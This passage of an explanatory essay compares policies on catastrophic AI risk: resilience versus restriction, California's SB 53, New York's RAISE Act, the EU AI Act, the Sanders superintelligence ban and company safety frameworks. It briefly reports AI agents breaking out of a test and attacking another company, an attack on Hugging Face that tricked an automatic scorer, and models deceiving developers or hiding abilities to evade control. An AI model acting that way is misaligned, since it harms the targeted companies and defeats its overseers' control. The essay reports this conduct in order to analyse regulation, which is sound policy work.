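The history of computer security is their best evidence. Early internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Society responded by making computers more secure rather than restricting them. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and fixed problems faster. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have gained more than attackers because they know their own systems better.

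This comparison understates what has changed. An older tool finds flaws, but a person has to exploit them. In OpenAI's test, two months after the essay appeared, the agents both found ways to attack another company and carried out the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect a rough transition, particularly for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. They want to pay experts to look for flaws in those systems with AI's help, and to offer rewards for finding them, as software companies already do.

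A resilience approach to biological attacks would target the steps an attacker must take after getting advice from a chatbot. A terrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments could screen orders for genetic material, track dangerous substances, and ask trusted experts to test whether AI could help an attacker get around these barriers. These measures work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

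RAND's team gave similar advice, based on its three extinction cases. It recommended smaller nuclear stockpiles, tighter control of the gases that could overheat the planet, better pandemic surveillance, and research on AI safety. The first two reduce hazards without restricting AI, since dismantling warheads, for example, leaves fewer for an AI to launch.

#### Single points of failure

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restriction makes society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful AI, many hospitals and banks will rely on the same model, so a single flaw could affect all of them. This happened in the 2000s, when computer worms spread quickly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

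Suppose that 1,000 hospitals depend on one model with a 5 percent chance of a disabling flaw. Either all of them fail or none do, and the average number of failures is 50. If the hospitals instead divide equally among ten models, each with its own independent 5 percent chance of such a flaw, the average is still 50. The chance that at least one group of 100 hospitals fails is now 40 percent, but the chance that all 1,000 fail drops from 5 percent to about one in ten trillion. Using several models therefore makes partial failures more common but total failure almost impossible, as long as the models don't share the same flaws.

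A country that relies only on keeping AI scarce has no other defense if thieves copy a restricted model or a discovery makes training much cheaper. Restriction also concentrates power in the companies and officials who keep their access, and leaves few outsiders able to study the most capable models for dangers. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies may respond to restriction by letting models make more safety decisions on their own and giving them more access to users' private data. They think this could give AI the power that restriction was meant to deny it.

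The objection that restrictions concentrate power is stronger against a license that only three companies can afford than against a halt that binds all companies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan would postpone superintelligence to 2040 while spreading power among more companies and countries. It is uncertain whether governments could do both, because they would have to inspect each additional company.

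#### Why governments underinvest

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments underinvest in resilience because ordinary policymaking is difficult. Resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to act on warnings. In the United States, decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made this very hard. By contrast, a president can restrict a company with one order, and the burden falls on the businesses that created the risk, which many people find satisfying. By May 2026, the federal government had not taken concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

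This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their recommendation, because a policy that depends on a competent government offers little protection in a country without one. They answer that governments need to improve anyway, because other dangerous technologies will follow AI. A worldwide halt isn't an easy alternative either, since it would also demand great competence, including from rival governments that distrust each other.

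### Whether resilience could work against a superintelligence

The most serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience works only against dangers that people can survive and recover from. Society learned to defend itself against computer worms because engineers could study each outbreak and fix what had failed. If the first serious AI failure kills everyone or permanently ends human control, nobody will get to learn from it. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defensive technology would keep up, even with investment, because some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

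Another difficulty may be that vulnerability in the risk formula is a fixed property of whatever is exposed. That is reasonable for earthquakes, which strike buildings regardless of how weak they are, but an intelligent attacker can look for the weakest target. Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals has an independent 1 percent chance of being breached if attacked. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, while one who can try all of them is almost certain to get into at least one. If every hospital halves its vulnerability, the first attacker's chance falls to 0.5 percent, but the second still succeeds more than 99 percent of the time.

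Even then, good resilience would confine the damage to one hospital. Societies can also make it harder for an AI to meet RAND's conditions, such as controlling physical systems and running without human maintainers. Benthall suggests studying how people could exploit an AI's own vulnerabilities by sabotaging its supply of energy and components. These measures could stop an AI only somewhat more capable than people, or give people time to notice it. They offer much less protection against an AI as far beyond human opponents as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

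Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation looks appealing and may even be necessary. They reject it because they don't expect such a system in the foreseeable future. The policy dispute therefore depends heavily on the factual dispute about how fast AI will gain power.

### The cost of being wrong

A government that cannot settle that dispute can compare the costs of each mistake. Regret is the difference between the result of the policy a government chose and the result of the best policy available in the same world. The table uses invented losses on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is as bad as certain extinction:

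| Policy | Superintelligence is near and uncontrollable | AI is normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict AI | Loss 40, regret 0 | Loss 12, regret 10 |
| Build resilience and spread AI widely | Loss 90, regret 50 | Loss 2, regret 0 |

In the first world, restriction still carries a loss of 40 because it might fail. In the second, the loss is 12 because people lose some of AI's benefits and a few companies gain too much power. The worst regret is 10 for restriction and 50 for resilience, so a government that wanted to minimize its worst regret would restrict AI. To minimize average regret, it would restrict AI only if it thought the first world had a probability above one in six.

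That threshold depends on how well restriction works. If restriction reduced the loss in the first world only from 90 to 80, the regret from relying on resilience would be 10, and the threshold would rise to 50 percent. If it didn't reduce the loss at all, it would never be the better choice. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can enforce nonproliferation is therefore as important as their claim that superintelligence is far off, and supporters of a halt have to answer both.

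A government could also build resilience without spreading the most capable AI, and prepare an off switch without using it yet. Suppose this mixed policy has a loss of 48 in the first world, because the government acts later, and 3 in the second. Its regrets are 8 and 1, and it has the lowest average regret when the first world's probability is between about 2 and 53 percent. But this range assumes the warning comes in time. If acting late raised the loss in the first world to 80, the mixed policy would be best only between about 9 and 18 percent.

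### What helps in both worlds

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever AI turns out to be. One group protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets. Another builds knowledge and skill through research on AI's risks, transparency from developers and more technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting and whistleblower protections.

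People who fear extinction want many of the same measures as critics of the extinction framing. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Both groups also have reason to want stronger security for model weights, since theft could defeat a halt and is one of the shocks Narayanan and Kapoor want society to prepare for. Much of the monitoring required for an off switch would also reveal ordinary failures.

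Kasirzadeh's proposal combines the two approaches more directly, pairing central oversight to guard against a single abrupt catastrophe with distributed monitoring of how smaller disruptions spread and interact. For example, a national agency could inspect the few companies able to train the largest models, while hospital and electricity regulators watch for local failures. This works only if these bodies share what they find, because a pattern of small failures may be visible only when the failures are seen together.

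### Where the policies conflict

The conflict comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining measures, which include releasing models openly, making powerful AI widely available to defenders and dividing authority among competing regulators. These measures keep any one company or official from gaining too much power, but they also give more people the means to build or misuse a dangerous system.

The hospital example shows why both sides can be right. With ten independent models instead of one, the chance of at least one failure rises from 5 to 40 percent, while the chance that all fail falls almost to zero. Society should therefore prefer ten models if it can survive one failure, but if a single failure would kill everyone, one model is much safer than ten, and having none is safer still.

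Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. This is sensible advice for regulators, because a legislature can merge or divide their powers again later. It works badly for open models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a company can always release a closed model later. But waiting may also give the few companies that control closed models time to secure their position.

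A staged release would reduce the conflict. Defenders could use a new model for several months before its developer made it public, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release can give defenders time to prepare. This could work for a model that is good at finding security flaws, because people could fix the flaws before the release. It would not work for a model able to take over by itself, which would be dangerous inside the company even before its release.

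## Which harms laws and company rules are written to prevent

A few laws already apply to what AI companies do with a model before they release it. Legislators writing such a law have to define the harm that companies must guard against, and most of their definitions describe a sudden event that kills dozens of people. Such an event is far smaller than extinction and far more abrupt than the slow collapse or loss of influence that some critics fear.

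### California and New York

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest models and ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. A year later he signed its successor, Senate Bill 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as less strict. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

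The new law is about "catastrophic risk." In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
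- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The strictest duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies qualify. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

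Extinction would far exceed the law's 50-person threshold, so the law covers it, but a company has the same duties whether its model might kill 51 people or 8 billion. The law also doesn't limit how much risk a company may take. A company whose own researchers estimated a 10 percent chance of extinction could comply by publishing an honest plan and following it.

The words "single incident" exclude most harm that builds up over many incidents. If AI systems carried out 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but no single theft would come near it. A court might treat one coordinated campaign as a single incident, but it could hardly do so for unrelated crimes by different users.

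Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Most kinds require a death, an injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not qualify, because it injured nobody and it is debatable whether tricking an automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

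New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it copies California's thresholds for casualties, damage, computing power and revenue. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Victims cannot sue under the act, but fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.006 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

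An earlier draft of New York's bill had a narrower test, under which a harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, that test would not have covered a company that ran a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. California's "foreseeable and material" can cover a risk of that size, and New York's final version uses the same words.

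These two laws are unusual, because most state AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination and consumer protection, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. That is some evidence against the claim that fear of catastrophe has pushed ordinary harms off legislators' agendas. Both laws face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, in which President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard."

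Newsom's objection to a focus on the largest models also applies to the law he signed, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks "in the future," and that they might then need another law. Models below the threshold may already pose such risks, including those from larger companies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, some of the world's most capable models fall below its threshold.

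### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses a much broader term, "systemic risk," for risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact, and can spread as other companies build on those models. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from one incident. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission begin enforcing them in August 2026.

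The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, has no equivalent in California's definition. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests considering democratic processes, economic security, mental health and the concentration of power, and asking whether a harm could trigger others or be irreversible.

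Much of this matches what Kasirzadeh fears. But each company assesses only its own models, whereas gradual disempowerment would come from thousands of organizations using many different ones. Every developer could truthfully report that its model made little difference. The definition also excludes harm from large numbers of weaker systems, because a systemic risk has to come from the most advanced capabilities. Other parts of the Act regulate particular uses, such as hiring, but they do not measure the combined effect of those uses.

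The Code is also stricter than California's law because it requires signatories to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and to hold back any model that exceeds that level. But each company proposes its own level, so it faces the problem Narayanan and Kapoor identified, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extinction.

### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity." The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on any system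 trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had the staff and rules to oversee that work.

The bill covers some existential catastrophes in which nobody dies, because it includes disempowerment. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave undermining the US government as an example. The summary also covered AI that only matched people "across a broad range of domains or tasks," a test that existing models might have met. Within three weeks, the sponsors changed "match or exceed" to "exceed."

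The bill would also outlaw any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes two: the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system would be illegal even if nobody had used it to do harm, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

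Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would make existing AI illegal. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which described today's models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI." People could argue about whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

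Reason's reading seems right, although it may not trouble the sponsors, who think companies have already gone too far. A bigger problem is that the bill appears to be inconsistent about existing models. Pausing work on advanced AI until there are rules implies that companies can later continue, but if their models already have a forbidden trait, they would stay illegal whatever the new department decided. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could partly solve this. That might work for knowledge about weapons. Removing a model's ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because the model may also lose much of its ability to write software.

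In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term once and never defines it. A definition would have to distinguish an AI that runs a research program from one that helps an engineer fix code, and many cases fall between the two.

The bill's supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and has not become law. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach." Gary Marcus, who doubts that AI will kill everyone, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause lasting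 years. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country. British legislators have their own bill to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Another federal proposal covers both superintelligence and slower harms. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up a testing program under the Secretary of Energy. As Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains, the program would assess superintelligence and prepare for extreme cases, possibly by nationalizing AI projects. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and AI that hides its abilities, but also major harm to civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets. One bill can therefore address both a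 takeover and the erosion of people's economic position, but calling the second an "incident" is awkward because a labor market can decline for years without a distinct event.

### What companies promise

AI companies' own rules set a higher threshold for harm than state laws do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm," defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Those amounts are at least 20 times California's threshold for casualties and 100 times its threshold for damage. OpenAI tracked three kinds of ability against this standard: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A danger qualified only if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes most harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework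 and left it to other policies.

The 2023 version of OpenAI's rules included existential risk in catastrophic risk. The 2025 definition of severe harm did not mention it, even though the extinction argument starts from a model that improves itself. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite the rules again. By November the company required safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

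Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used similar figures: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its current policy also has a threshold based on the speed of research, which applies if AI is accelerating progress or if the company expects it to. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. The ability to accelerate research is close to one of the precursors in the Sanders bill. Developers could go to prison under the bill for building a system with that ability, while Anthropic's policy lets the company decide when the threshold applies and how to respond.

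| Text | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Minimum size of harm | Mentions humanity's end | Slow or cumulative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | Serious effects of the most capable models on health, safety, security, rights or society | No number | No | Yes in principle, one company at a time |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Help with weapons, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, evading control | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident | No | No |
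| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | The same as California's | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Superhuman ability, ability to destroy or disempower humanity, or a precursor trait | None, because the ability is enough | Yes | Only if one system could plan and carry it out |
| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Under revision | Dangerous biological, chemical, hacking or self-improvement abilities | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Only if impossible to remedy, and only from the tracked abilities |

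### Suing over harm already done

Courts can act without any of these definitions. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

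Even if every allegation is true, the harm might never count as catastrophic under California's law. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unrelated conversations, each death would be a separate incident. Lawsuits can address this cumulative harm because a court can consider one victim at a time, or a company's conduct toward all its customers.

California's own suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, is closer to the concerns of people who fear extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No one died, so the case will help show whether a court can hold an AI company responsible for a warning sign as well as a disaster.

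### The case for regulating observable failures

These suits fit an argument that Kasirzadeh (2025) made in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an essay for Tech Policy Press. She thinks laws should target specific, observable failures, so that legislators do not have to decide whether a superintelligence is likely. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree that financial models should resist manipulation and self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Companies would also have measurable standards instead of speculative pledges to prevent doomsday.

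Her evidence includes a review, with Balint Gyevnar, of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. Legislators could therefore draw on a large body of engineering work, but the number of papers on a danger doesn't measure how great it is, because researchers tend to study problems they can test.

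Kasirzadeh proposes compulsory testing and disclosure for AI in safety-critical settings, independent bodies that audit models and check companies' claims, public funding for open-source monitoring tools, and a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. The database would fill a gap in California's law. Agents that break out of a test and attack another company are clearly a near miss, whether or not anyone was hurt and whatever the agents' goal was.

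She anticipates the objection that fixes for present systems will not work on a superintelligence. She replies that aircraft inspection also began with simple checks and became strict over decades as people learned from failures. The comparison supports starting now, but like the history of computer worms, it applies only if people survive each failure and can learn from it.

The objection is stronger against lawsuits than against her proposals, most of which would operate before anyone was hurt. A court normally awards damages after the harm, and the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Take a company worth $1 trillion, and value each life at $10 million. The company could pay for 100,000 deaths. If it runs a 1 percent risk of killing that many people, its expected liability is $10 billion, which equals the expected harm. If it runs a 1 percent risk of killing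 all 8 billion people, the expected harm is $800 trillion, but its expected liability is still $10 billion at most. (It would really be zero, since nobody would be left to sue.)

Liability deters a company less when the harm it risks causing exceeds what it could pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts could add punitive damages when a small accident reveals that a company was running a much larger risk that it could never have paid for. Companies would have a reason to prevent near misses. A court would still need to estimate the larger risk, so the dispute about probabilities would move from the legislature to the courtroom. The remedy also does nothing if no smaller failure precedes the first serious one.

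### Dangers outside the definitions

The state laws might not cover a coup carried out with obedient AI. If the head of an AI company secretly ordered its models to disable an army's weapons while a few accomplices seized the government, the models would be following human orders and would not have escaped anyone's control. California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not apply unless the models also helped with a weapon of mass destruction. The coup would be a crime, but prosecutors could act only if it failed. The European Code comes closer to covering such a coup because it mentions concentration of power, but only as one of many risks that companies should consider.

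The laws also exempt some government uses of AI. California and New York exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. These exemptions have legal reasons, since a state has little authority over the US army and the EU leaves national security to its member states. But a government could therefore build much of the surveillance and automated force that a lasting dictatorship would need without triggering these laws.

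Gradual disempowerment is even harder to address in a statute because it could happen without any company breaking a rule, and the people harmed could not point to the decision that took away their influence. Legislators could require the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose, but they would also have to decide who must act on the results and when.

The laws also apply only within their jurisdictions, a limit that matters most for extinction. A chatbot company that leaves California to avoid its rules can no longer easily harm Californians as customers, but a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people worldwide. For this reason, the Sanders bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements. The day before its sponsors introduced it, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and repeated his opposition to a "globalist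 scheme to control" AI.
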